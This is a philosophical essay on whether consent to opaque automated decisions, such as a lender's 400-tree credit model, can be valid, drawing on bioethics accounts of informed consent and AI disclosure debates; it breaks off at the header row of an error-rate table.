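# Consent to automated decisions when no explanation is both accurate and simple

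## The problem and the argument that such consent is empty

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a public office pays them a benefit. A decision is automated if software produces it and no human meaningfully weighs the outcome. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns, and the deploying organisation is the body that uses the software, such as the bank or the benefits office.

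Organisations that use software to make decisions about people often ask them to agree to this, or let them refuse. Valid consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong a person, as a patient's consent does for surgery. On the usual view, consent is valid only if the person understands what she is agreeing to. For some software that looks impossible, because every accurate account of how it works seems too long and intricate for her to follow. If so, her consent is empty, and ticking the box gives the organisation no permission it didn't already have.

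### How software gets from facts to a decision

Many of these systems contain a trained model, which is a procedure that takes in facts about a person and outputs a number. A developer trains it by running a learning program over past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The program adjusts the procedure until its numbers fit those outcomes, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The number is the score, and in lending it usually stands for the chance that the applicant will repay. The deploying organisation picks a threshold, and the software approves the people who score above it and refuses the rest.

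A lending rule can be simple enough to state in one sentence and still have surprising effects. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, simulated a cautious lender that approves a loan only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around the applicant's predicted chance of repayment is above 90%. All applicants, white and non-white, had the same true chance of repaying, 95%. The lender still refused non-white applicants whenever they made up less than 30% of the population, because the model's data included too few of them to make the interval narrow enough.

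The score is harder to explain than the threshold, and how much harder depends on the model. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* that if a single tree is used for credit scoring, one can trace every step from income, employment history, credit history and loan amount to the result, and then tell the applicant the basis of the decision. Lenders who want better predictions may combine many trees.

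Take a hypothetical woman who applies online for a loan. The lender holds 30 facts about her, among them her income, her debts, her missed payments and how long she has had her job. Its model consists of several hundred decision trees, say 400, and each tree asks at most six questions. At the end of its path a tree gives out a small number, positive or negative. The software adds up the 400 numbers and converts the total into a probability:

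total = tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree 400

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A lender asks a loan applicant to tick a box accepting automated assessment before she submits the form. If she prefers, an employee will assess the application instead.

Each step in this model is easy to understand. Her case runs through up to 2,400 questions, and the whole model contains up to 25,200, since a full tree of this depth has 63. At five seconds a question, she could read them all in 35 hours. She still wouldn't have a simple account of how her income affects the result, which is presumably what she wants, because income appears in many trees, combined with different facts each time. An extra thousand euros may raise the total for someone with a long employment record but leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for someone with recent debts. A higher income could therefore help most applicants without helping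 her.

Other models contain no questions to read. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, turns inputs into outputs through long sequences of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, are set during training, and a large network has billions of them. Goodman and Flaxman rank neural networks as perhaps the hardest models to explain. They also describe combinations of trees as particularly challenging, because each prediction pools many separate results.

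### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Researchers call such models opaque. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller 2025) quotes a widely used definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) stresses that opacity in this sense is relative to a person, and adds that the elements that matter vary from person to person. For example, the engineer who maintains the lender's model may need to know its parameters, which would be of no use to the loan applicant.

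Goodman and Flaxman cite the information scholar Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three reasons people don't understand how an automated decision was made.

One reason applicants may not get an explanation is secrecy. The lender knows, or could find out, why the model scores people as it does, but does not disclose it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. Organisations usually defend it by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will "game" the system, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that either defence can hide bias or poor work. Legislators can end this secrecy by requiring disclosure.

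Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. Most people could not understand the lender's code even if they had it. Someone who can read the code could remove this obstacle by telling the applicant in ordinary words what it does.

A model can be so complex that its decisions remain opaque even after full disclosure and expert help. Suppose the lender publishes everything and the applicant hires an expert. The expert can read out any of the 25,200 questions and redo the sum, but may still have no short, accurate explanation to give the applicant. Burrell traces this to a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises over many variables at once and the scale on which people reason. Only this kind of opacity creates the problem about consent discussed here. If the applicant is ignorant because the lender is hiding something, the obvious response is for the lender to disclose it.

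Müller also distinguishes three kinds of opacity but defines them differently. Opacity is "shallow" when the institution could find out the reasons for an output but the person affected cannot, "standard" when the experts cannot either, and "deep" when nobody could. Deep opacity arises because what people can learn from a body of data depends on methods and further data that do not exist yet, and it mainly raises privacy concerns. The loan applicant's difficulty is closest to standard opacity.

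Complexity of this sort does not require machine learning. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, observe that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed human cognitive limits even when officials wrote all of them, as they do for many benefit systems. Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate technical opacity, because a deploying organisation can disclose the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the error rates for different groups even when the model itself is inscrutable. The loan applicant could learn all of that in a few minutes, but she still could not learn how the model gets from 30 facts to a score.

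### Consenting, opting out and contesting

The lender could give the applicant any of three powers. If it asks for her consent, the automated assessment goes ahead only if she says yes. If it gives her an opt-out, the assessment goes ahead unless she says no. If it lets her contest the outcome, she can challenge the decision as wrong and ask the lender to reverse it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, accepts explicit consent as one of three grounds for a fully automated decision with serious effects, and also gives the person who consented a right to contest the result.

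Consenting to a decision and contesting it call for different knowledge because they happen at different times. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) distinguishes failing to understand the logic of a model as a whole from failing to understand the reasons behind one particular output. If an applicant contests a refusal, the lender can try to explain that output. When she is deciding whether to consent, there is no output yet, so the lender can tell her only how the model treats applicants in general, which is usually harder to convey. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) interpret the GDPR's notification duties similarly. They argue that the notice can concern only the general functioning of the system because the organisation must give it before automated decision-making starts. The lender could run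 the model first and explain the result before asking for consent, but it would then have already carried out the assessment for which it wants permission.

### The argument

Three more definitions make it possible to state the argument exactly. A material fact is one that a person must at least hear about, and on stricter views must understand, before her consent can be valid. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what in the system produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. It is simple if the decision subject can read and follow it in the time the choice allows. The argument then runs:

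1. Consent is valid only if the person understands the material facts.
2. How the system reaches its decisions is a material fact.
3. A person can understand how the system reaches its decisions only through an explanation that is both faithful and simple.
4. For some systems, no explanation is both faithful and simple.

Therefore, consent to those systems is not valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Each premise has some support. The first rests on an idea familiar from medicine, that a patient who signs a form without understanding which operation it describes has not agreed to that operation. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) applies the same idea to data and warns that people can have information available without understanding it.

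One can support the second premise with Vaassen's (2022) argument in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can stop people from effectively shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. If the loan applicant cannot tell what determines her score, she cannot judge how paying off a debt or changing jobs would affect her chances of borrowing. However, Vaassen is concerned with whether such algorithms should be used at all, and the claim that a person must understand them before she can consent goes a step further.

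The third premise rules out two kinds of explanation. A printout of all 400 trees is accurate but useless to her. A leaflet that lists income, debts and missed payments as "the main factors" is easy to read, but if those are not the main factors in her case, she has agreed to a different system from the one that will assess her.

On premise 4, Peters (2022) says in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that for some black-box systems, no account of what determines their outputs can be exhaustive, fully faithful and intelligible, even in principle. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model superfluous. Both claims concern complete explanations. Premise 4 is stronger, since an explanation might leave out a great deal and still be correct about what it includes.

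Others have made similar arguments. Müller holds that people who face an opaque system cannot give informed consent, because being informed would require knowing at least the main implications of consenting. That claim is about consequences, whereas premise 2 is about how the system works, and a person might know one without the other. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask what could entitle anyone to hold power over others through automated decision systems, and consider consent as one possible answer. They expect that even with much better explanation methods, some of the public will be unable or unwilling to understand these systems well enough for meaningful consent. They also argue that people often have no reasonable alternative to an automated system and so do not agree voluntarily. They conclude that consent suits low-stakes uses at best.

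The numbered argument does not depend on the complaint about alternatives. It applies to the loan applicant even though an employee will assess her if she asks. It also leaves open whether the lender wrongs her. A bank may be entitled to choose its borrowers by a method they have not agreed to, and Stone and Mittelstadt allow that those who set the conditions of loans may already hold that power legitimately. The conclusion is only that ticking the box adds nothing to whatever entitlement the lender already had.

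The same reasoning extends to opt-outs. Suppose the lender replaces the consent box with a notice that it will assess applications automatically unless the applicant objects. The applicant reads this and does nothing. She knows no more about the model than she would have when ticking the box, so if her consent would have been uninformed, her silence is too. Silence may be worse evidence of agreement, since people are also silent when they have not noticed the question. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, asks what meaningful consent would look like and then what it would take to opt out meaningfully. The reasoning does not apply to an applicant who does opt out by asking for a human assessor. She has given no permission that her ignorance could invalidate, just as a patient's refusal binds the surgeon however little the patient knows about the operation.

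If premise 1 is false, the applicant's consent can be valid even though she does not understand what she is agreeing to, perhaps because it is enough that the lender told her the facts and neither deceived nor pressured her. If premise 2 is false, she needs to know other things, such as what she could lose by the decision, but not how the model reaches it. In *AI, big data, and the future of consent*, Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi (2021) compare this to a patient consenting to a heart operation without knowing how the heart works. If premise 3 is false, she can come to understand the model in some other way, for example by trying different answers on the form and watching the score change, or a simple account that is only roughly right can give her enough understanding. If premise 4 is false, every system, however many trees or parameters it has, has some explanation that is accurate in what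 it reports and short enough for her to follow before she ticks the box.

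## What consent requires a person to understand

Premise 1 is that consent is valid only if the person understands the material facts. The main codes of research ethics set the same requirement. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments, requires "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" from anyone who takes part in an experiment. But several philosophers now argue that a person can give valid consent while understanding far less than the codes demand. Most of them write about patients and volunteers in medical trials, but much of their reasoning applies to consent of any kind.

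### What consent does

People have claims over their bodies and property that others have a duty to respect. A person who consents waives one of these claims. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) defines valid consent as an act by which someone successfully waives her right against a particular action. The waiver is usually narrow. A patient who allows her doctor to draw blood has not allowed anyone else to draw it, and she has not allowed the doctor to hug her.

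It is harder to say what the loan applicant waives, because she may have no claim over how a bank chooses its borrowers. Suppose she does have a claim that software alone should not decide on her application, which is roughly what the GDPR gives people when a decision has serious effects. Ticking the box then waives that claim for this lender and this application, but doesn't permit the lender to pass her score to an insurer.

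Writers on informed consent usually list four conditions for validity: the person must be competent, whoever asks for her consent must disclose certain facts, she must understand what she is agreeing to, and she must agree voluntarily, without threats or manipulation. Klincewicz and Frank's *Consequences of unexplainable machine learning for the notions of a trusted doctor* explains that competence in medicine means being able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate one's situation and reason about one's options. The loan applicant is competent and can choose to have an employee assess her instead, so only disclosure and understanding are in doubt.

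### Consent as autonomous authorisation

The best-known version of the demanding view is Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). For them, consenting to an operation means autonomously authorising it, which a patient can't do without understanding it. As Dougherty (2020) reports in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, they hold that she must understand what the operation is, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. She may learn this from any source, so a surgeon having an operation in her own specialty needs no briefing. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, add that on this view the patient must understand whatever she herself would consider relevant to her decision. If the loan applicant would consider it relevant how her income affects her score, she doesn't meet this standard unless she understands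 that.

Many patients in clinical trials misunderstand what they have agreed to. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29% wrongly believed that the trial treatment had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. In the same survey, 64% did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If Faden and Beauchamp are right about what consent requires, a good deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent.

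Researchers carried on much as before, but this is weak evidence because they had an interest in doing so. A study of biobanks, which store tissue for research, provides better evidence. A panel of experts agreed on a list of facts that donors must understand, then learned that a third of prospective donors still did not understand every fact after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude donors who had missed them. Once they thought about actual people, they apparently believed that consent required less understanding than they had first said.

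The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises a different difficulty. A doctor treats a patient fairly and gives her a simple explanation that she could follow, but she doesn't try. It seems harsh to say that the doctor then operates without valid consent. A defender of the demanding view can reply that a real opportunity to decide autonomously is enough. This reply works for the patient but not for the loan applicant, who couldn't follow the model however hard she tried.

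Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) instead treats consent as an act of communication, in which one person tells another that she waives particular norms, such as the norm against cutting her. Any description of what she is agreeing to leaves something out, so consent can be only so specific. Readers disagree about how much understanding this account requires. Dougherty takes it to require that the patient understand everything the doctor must disclose, because otherwise the two have failed to communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it for the lighter requirement that, to maintain trust and deter abuse, patients need only be able to get the information easily if they suspect that something is wrong. A lender could meet the lighter requirement with a short notice and a file that the applicant, or an adviser she trusts, may open.

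### Separating disclosure from understanding

Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that a doctor's duty to tell a patient something does not imply that the patient has to understand it. In his view, researchers must take reasonable steps to explain a trial but need not do whatever it takes to ensure comprehension. When independent reviewers have found that a trial's likely benefits to the participant outweigh its risks, the participant need only know what consenting means and have a basic description of what will happen to him, such as injections. Because the argument depends on someone else having looked after the participant's interests, a lender could use it only if someone independent had checked that its scoring served applicants well.

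Millum and Bromwich use a pair of cases to separate the two requirements more completely. In both, a researcher asks a man to take an experimental drug, tells him about risks A and B, and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands everything she says and agrees. In the first case, A and B are the only risks she knows of. In the second, she also knows of risk C but doesn't mention it. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although he is equally ignorant of C in both. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the fault lies in what the researcher did, because she took control of his decision by withholding C.

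The cases show that valid consent doesn't require him to understand every relevant fact. They show less clearly why withholding a fact invalidates consent, because his state of mind differs slightly between them. He presumably believes the researcher has told him about every important risk she knows of, and in the second version this belief is false. Someone who thinks false beliefs are what invalidate consent can therefore accept both verdicts.

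Millum and Bromwich derive a rule from the idea of control. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. If nobody at the lender has a short, accurate account of how the model treats income, the lender isn't withholding one. But the lender knows that it has no such account, and an applicant may well assume that a bank can explain its own decisions, so the lender should tell her that it can't.

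The lender must also put the facts in a form the applicant can use. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls what he learns just as much as if she had said nothing. They say the same of any format that researchers know people don't understand, if a better one is available. Giving the applicant a printout of 400 decision trees would fail this test if the lender could have told her something useful in a paragraph.

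They set a much lower requirement for understanding. The person must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Without this knowledge, she isn't consenting. If a patient mishears a doctor's request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic, his "yes" does not give the doctor permission. But a person can agree to an action without knowing its risks or purpose, as people do when they lend a friend the car without asking why. Bromwich and Millum (2013) had already concluded that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose.

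The applicant can easily meet these three requirements. She knows that ticking the box is agreeing, that she can ask for an employee, and that otherwise software will decide. She may imagine a checklist when the software actually uses 400 decision trees, but *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people can communicate without picturing the same thing. If a friend texts that she is waiting in her car, someone who imagines a red Corvette has still understood the message, even if the car is a white Mini. The paper also describes a harder case. Vincent agrees to have a doctor insert a needle into his arm, thinking of the kind used for blood tests. The doctor uses a much wider biopsy needle, which Vincent would have refused if he had known. An applicant who would accept a checklist but never an inscrutable model is more like Vincent than like the person who imagined a Corvette.

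Even when a person's understanding meets this low bar, it may be wrong to go ahead. Millum and Bromwich consider Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a device that surgeons implant in the brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks, skims the form and asks nothing. He may know enough for valid consent, but they accept that it could still be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and this duty grows with the stakes. On this view, a lender should do more to make sure an applicant understands when it offers a mortgage than when it offers credit for a washing machine, even if the consent is valid in both cases.

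Dougherty thinks consent is valid only if the person has some of this understanding. He imagines a refugee trapped under a damaged shelter and a medic who shares no language with him. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would be safer for his spine, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. A third option, propping up the shelter with a beam, would crush his foot. The medic asks by gesture whether he may move him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing and has explained as much as he can, and the refugee understands the request. Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up is still not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must instead go by what is best for the refugee.

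Dougherty's view, that a person must know about the major risks and benefits and the main alternatives, fits the case better than Millum and Bromwich's. They could say that the thumbs-up is valid and that the medic's duty of care determines what he should do. This seems less natural, because if the refugee is paralysed, it would be odd for the medic to justify himself by saying that the man had agreed. Dougherty's view is also modest, since it does not require a person to understand minor side effects or the purpose of a study for consent to be valid, though a researcher may still have to disclose them.

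### What the legal standards would ask of a lender

Courts have used three standards to answer the narrower question of how much a doctor must tell a patient. None was written for lenders, but each can be applied to them.

The reasonable-physician standard requires a doctor to disclose what doctors customarily disclose. Under the same standard, a lender would have to disclose what respectable lenders customarily disclose. If they all print only "we use automated assessment", that sentence would be enough. Custom can be a poor guide, as Klincewicz and Frank show with a 1961 study in which the great majority of physicians routinely withheld cancer diagnoses from patients. They present the Bolam test, from a 1957 English case, as the British version of this standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, the standard has since lost much of its influence on courts in England, Wales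 and the United States.

The reasonable-patient standard asks what an average patient would want to know. An average loan applicant would probably want to know that no employee will look at her form, what information the software uses, how often it turns down people who would have repaid, and how to get a human assessor. All of this fits on half a page. She would probably also want to know what would raise her score, but the lender may have no accurate general answer. Klincewicz and Frank object that the standard is vague and assumes that patients from different groups want to know much the same things. A freelancer with irregular earnings, for example, may care about facts that wouldn't occur to someone on a salary.

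Under the individual standard, disclosure depends on what this particular patient would want to know, given her own priorities, even if they are unusual. Suppose the applicant changed jobs last month and wants to know how much that will count against her. A lender using an online form won't learn this unless the form includes a question about what she wants to know. Millum and Bromwich recommend that researchers begin with the facts most people would want and then ask whether the participant would like to know more, and a lender could do the same by offering a phone line. But with the 400-tree model, the lender may have to answer that the effect of her job change depends on her other 29 facts.

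The more closely a standard follows what the applicant herself wants to know, the more trouble an opaque model causes. But all three standards govern what the doctor or lender has to say. A lender could satisfy any of them while the applicant remained confused, so they support a duty of disclosure but provide little support for premise 1.

### Agreeing without knowing

Some patients ask not to hear about the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common view that patients may waive their right to informed consent, although bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best. According to Dougherty, a patient's consent can still be valid if the doctor offered the information and she chose not to take it in, because she is then responsible for her ignorance and can't complain of it later. He says the same of people who tick a box to say they have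 read the terms and conditions, as long as the terms are of reasonable length.

This covers an applicant who ignores a clear half-page notice, but not her ignorance of how the model reaches its scores, because she never had a usable explanation to turn down. Her position is closer to that of a patient who tries to understand and fails. Dougherty thinks such a patient can sometimes accept the risk that comes with her ignorance. One objection is that nobody can accept a risk she doesn't know about. For example, a novice diver who has no idea that deep water exerts pressure cannot accept the dangers of pressure. Dougherty replies that a person can know that there is a risk, and roughly how large it is, without understanding its nature. A patient can learn from her doctor that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without ever understanding what they are. In the same way, an applicant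 can know that the software may well refuse her for reasons she won't be able to follow.

Someone who signs a form in a language she cannot read may not know what it permits, or even that it is a consent form, so her signature does not count as consent on any of these accounts. An applicant who gets only a printout of the decision trees is in a better position, provided she knows what she is allowing the lender to do with them.

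Suppose two friends both want the last ticket to a concert and agree to toss a coin for it. Neither can predict how the coin will land or trace the forces that decide it, yet the loser has no grounds for complaint. Both know that the odds are even, what each could lose, and that neither can steer the result. Their agreement meets even Faden and Beauchamp's test, since they would hardly consider the physics relevant. But if one friend has secretly weighted the coin, the other is not bound by the agreement.

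The coin is openly arbitrary, however, while the word "assessment" suggests that the result is related to whether the applicant will repay. If the lender drew lots and called it an assessment, the applicant would not have agreed to a lottery. Dougherty's discussion of surprises supports this. Someone who lets a friend surprise her doesn't know what is coming, but if it is a punch, she can fairly say she never agreed to it, because it was outside the range of things she had in mind. The applicant presumably has in mind facts about her money and her work. If the software scored her on the spelling in her emails, she could make the same complaint.

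### Ignorance and false belief

The woman who has just changed jobs reads the leaflet that lists income, debts and missed payments as the main factors, is relieved, and ticks the box. But the model gives great weight to how long applicants have had their jobs, and if she had known this she would have asked for the employee. Another applicant in the same position reads in a notice that the software combines 30 facts, including time in the current job, in ways the lender cannot accurately summarise. She thinks it over and also ticks the box.

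A simple but false explanation can damage consent more than an honest statement that no simple explanation is available. The woman with the leaflet feels better informed, but her consent is worse because she can't allow for a mistake she doesn't know she is making. The woman with the notice knows that there is something she doesn't know, so she can weigh that and choose the employee if it bothers her.

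Faden and Beauchamp's account does not easily capture this difference. Under it, both women lack something they would consider relevant, so neither authorises the assessment with full understanding. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, says the philosophers Arnon Keren and Ori Lev take a sharper view, on which false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy but ignorance does not.

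Millum and Bromwich think it matters where the false belief came from. Their example is a consent form for a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine. The form says that patients may "in rare cases" get a passing headache, although up to a third of them get a headache that isn't trivial. A doctor who uses such a form deceives the patient and so controls the decision. A lender that uses a leaflet it knows is wrong does the same. But if a patient gets a fair explanation and still forms a false belief about the risks on his own, Millum and Bromwich don't think that belief makes his consent invalid.

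Taylor disagrees with both. He considers a man who will take a drug for high blood pressure only if it has no sexual side effects, and whose doctor wrongly tells him that it has none. If she is lying, she has made the decision for him, so he does not decide autonomously. If she believes what she says, he does, because Taylor thinks that whether a person directs himself cannot depend on facts about a drug. Consent, however, can depend on such facts. On Taylor's account, someone who is wrong about a feature of the treatment that would have made him refuse has not consented to what actually happens, even if nobody deceived him.

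The two accounts differ on a lender that sincerely believes its leaflet. Millum and Bromwich would probably say that it exercises no illegitimate control. They say this about a researcher who doesn't know the published risks of her own drug, though they fault her for neglecting her professional duty to be well informed. On Taylor's account, the applicant agreed to an assessment based on three factors and got something else. Taylor seems closer to the truth, because the lender's good faith may excuse it for going ahead but doesn't change what the applicant agreed to.

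A false belief has this effect only if the person agreed because of it. If the woman with the leaflet would have ticked the box anyway, she can accuse the lender of carelessness, but she can't say that the leaflet got her to agree. Taylor makes a further exception for ignorance of alternatives. If someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he prefers, is also available, he has still consented to date Jill. That seems right about dating but less convincing for the refugee, who might have chosen to wait for the engineers if he had known they were coming.

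### What is left of premise 1

As it stands, premise 1 is too strong. People consent validly to drugs with unknown risks and to the toss of a coin, and a patient can decline to hear about side effects. But the refugee's case shows that more is necessary than a bare idea of the act, and the leaflet shows that understanding too little is not the only way to go wrong. The most demanding version that survives these cases is this:

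Consent is valid only if the person knows what she is permitting and how to refuse, and has a rough idea of the alternatives and of what she stands to gain or lose. It is also invalid if she agrees because of a false belief about any other material fact.

Millum and Bromwich would move the requirement about gains, losses and alternatives from consent to the duty of care. Faden and Beauchamp would add to what a person must understand. How rough that understanding may be presumably depends on the stakes, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, riskier and more consequential interventions call for more robust consent.

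Premise 1a alone does not make the loan applicant's consent meaningless. If the lender tells her plainly that it has no short, accurate explanation of how its model decides, she can agree knowing that she doesn't understand the model. To keep the original conclusion, someone would have to show that consent requires a person to actually know how the system decides, as well as the stakes and the alternatives.

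## Knowing how a system decides and knowing how well it decides

According to premise 2, how the system reaches its decisions is a material fact. The case of the woman who relied on the false leaflet shows that a mistaken belief about this can invalidate consent. It is less clear that an applicant has to know how the system decides, because the lender could tell her other things that seem more useful.

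At least six facts might matter to her before she ticks the box:

1. Software will decide, and no employee will weigh the result.
2. The software will use a particular set of 30 facts about her.
3. She may get the loan, or she may go without it and perhaps have a refusal on her record.
4. The software wrongly refuses a certain share of the people who would repay, and a larger share in some groups.
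5. An employee will assess her instead if she asks, and employees make mistakes too.
6. The software gets from the 30 facts to a score in a particular way.

The surviving version of premise 1 already requires a rough idea of the stakes and the alternative. The fact that software decides also seems material, since people regularly prefer human judgement. *Owning Decisions* notes that they do so even though research has repeatedly found human decisions flawed and biased. The list of data matters if it includes something she would rather keep from a lender, such as what she buys at the pharmacy. Only one of the six, the route from the facts to the score, is hard to explain.

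Knowing the route could mean knowing the general rules that relate inputs to outputs, how the code carries them out, or how a program produced one particular output. Vredenburgh (2021) borrows this distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel in *The Right to Explanation*. The applicant can't know how the software produced her score before it has done so, and she probably doesn't care about the code. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible as a claim about the general rules, meaning what counts for or against an applicant and roughly how much.

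### Medicines with unknown workings

Researchers still don't fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people have trusted it for decades, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI*. A patient who agrees to take it needs to know what it is for and what it might do to her, but nobody thinks uncertainty about how it works invalidates her consent.

According to Elanor Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), the philosopher Alex London thinks it is a mistake to demand explanations of all automated recommendations, because many clinical recommendations rest on strong evidence but have no good explanation, with or without AI. In his view, a patient has what she needs if careful tests show that the system diagnoses well.

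Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. A bank manager may have an equally plausible theory about why people who often change jobs don't repay their loans, and it may also be false.

Some people call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer explainable systems that are less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build them. A more accurate system does little good if doctors won't use it. This gives doctors a reason to want explanations, but it doesn't show that a patient needs one before she can consent.

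The comparison with medicines gives the lender only limited support. Babic and colleagues say that people trust a drug because of its trials and the regulator that approved it. If no outside body has tested the lender's model, the comparison shows only what the lender would have to do to deserve similar trust. Patients and doctors also usually want the same thing from a painkiller, whereas a lender wants to make money and an applicant wants a loan. And a lender's model, unlike a painkiller, can be used to reject someone for a bad reason.

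### Whether patients should hear about AI

Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether doctors who use AI to read scans and suggest treatments must tell their patients. These decisions are rarely fully automated, since a doctor usually weighs the output, but the debate shows which facts people regard as material to consent.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a doctor has obtained informed consent if she relies on an AI recommendation without telling the patient. He thinks US law generally doesn't require her to tell the patient. He sees a possible exception when the AI is used to cut costs rather than improve the patient's health, but he isn't certain the law requires disclosure even then.

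An ethical argument supports the same conclusion. Some fertility clinics use software to help choose embryos, and *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (2024) considers the argument that this changes nothing material because patients have already agreed to have embryos selected. In a focus group described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. Patients disagree with one another. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration*, a 2026 study of prostate cancer diagnosis, one man compared the doctor to a plumber, whom he wouldn't ask about his tools, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

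The plumber comparison holds only if the tool works about equally well for everyone. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) warns that systems can perform worse for children, patients with a high body mass index and people with non-white skin, because the training data include too few of them. *Race in the Machine* argues that people of colour should hear that medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal care. A system may also make a general assumption about patients that is wrong for a particular one. A patient at higher risk of error for any of these reasons might well want a second opinion, but she can't ask for one on those grounds unless she knows that AI was involved.

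Recent guidance mostly ties disclosure to how much the AI influences care. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026), the AI's influence is material when someone uses its output as a reason for choosing or excluding a treatment, or for deciding how urgent it is. The paper also warns that describing the model's architecture can distract from what the AI contributed and who checked it. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a one-sentence notice, a 30-second summary of the system's limits, including any groups for which it works less well, and a link for patients who want more. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and that Italian law requires it whenever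 AI is used in a patient's care.

Under these proposals, doctors would tell patients what the AI does and how it may fail, but explaining its inner workings would be optional. Telling patients about a tool is also no substitute for choosing a good one. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) makes the related argument that bioethics should separate respect for patients' autonomy from questions of benefit and justice.

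### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Elanor Taylor extends the case against explanation beyond medicine by asking what people want explanations for. They want to check whether a decision was fair, to pursue their own goals, and to see whether a system harms society. For these purposes, an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail to be useful. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because of her short loan history. She now knows what to work on, but not whether the bank was fair. The bank might count loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or because it is associated with wealth. To judge fairness, she needs to know the bank's reason for counting it.

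Taylor doubts that automated systems can supply such explanations. With a complex model, nobody may be able to say what made the difference, and the model has no reasons of its own. She therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. When calculated grades replaced exams for many British students in 2020, students from underperforming schools got lower grades. On Taylor's approach, an unjust pattern of results justifies a response even if nobody can trace its cause.

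Her point about reasons holds for the weight that each tree gives to loan history, which a learning program set and no one chose. But someone at the bank decided to include loan history and can say why. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons to themselves, but a disclosure rule can end that kind of secrecy.

Human decisions raise the same difficulty. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too, and suggests that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard. The lender's employee may not know exactly why one application struck her as riskier than another. If not knowing how the software decides made consent to it meaningless, consent to the employee's assessment would presumably be meaningless too. But the applicant does have a fair idea of the kinds of things loan officers consider.

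### What an error rate tells the applicant

Suppose the lender takes Taylor's advice. It tells the applicant that its software wrongly refuses 8% of the people who would repay, and 15% of those under 30, as she is. She has also banked there for six years. The lender's figures for past applicants who would have repaid look like this:

| Group | Would have repaid | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
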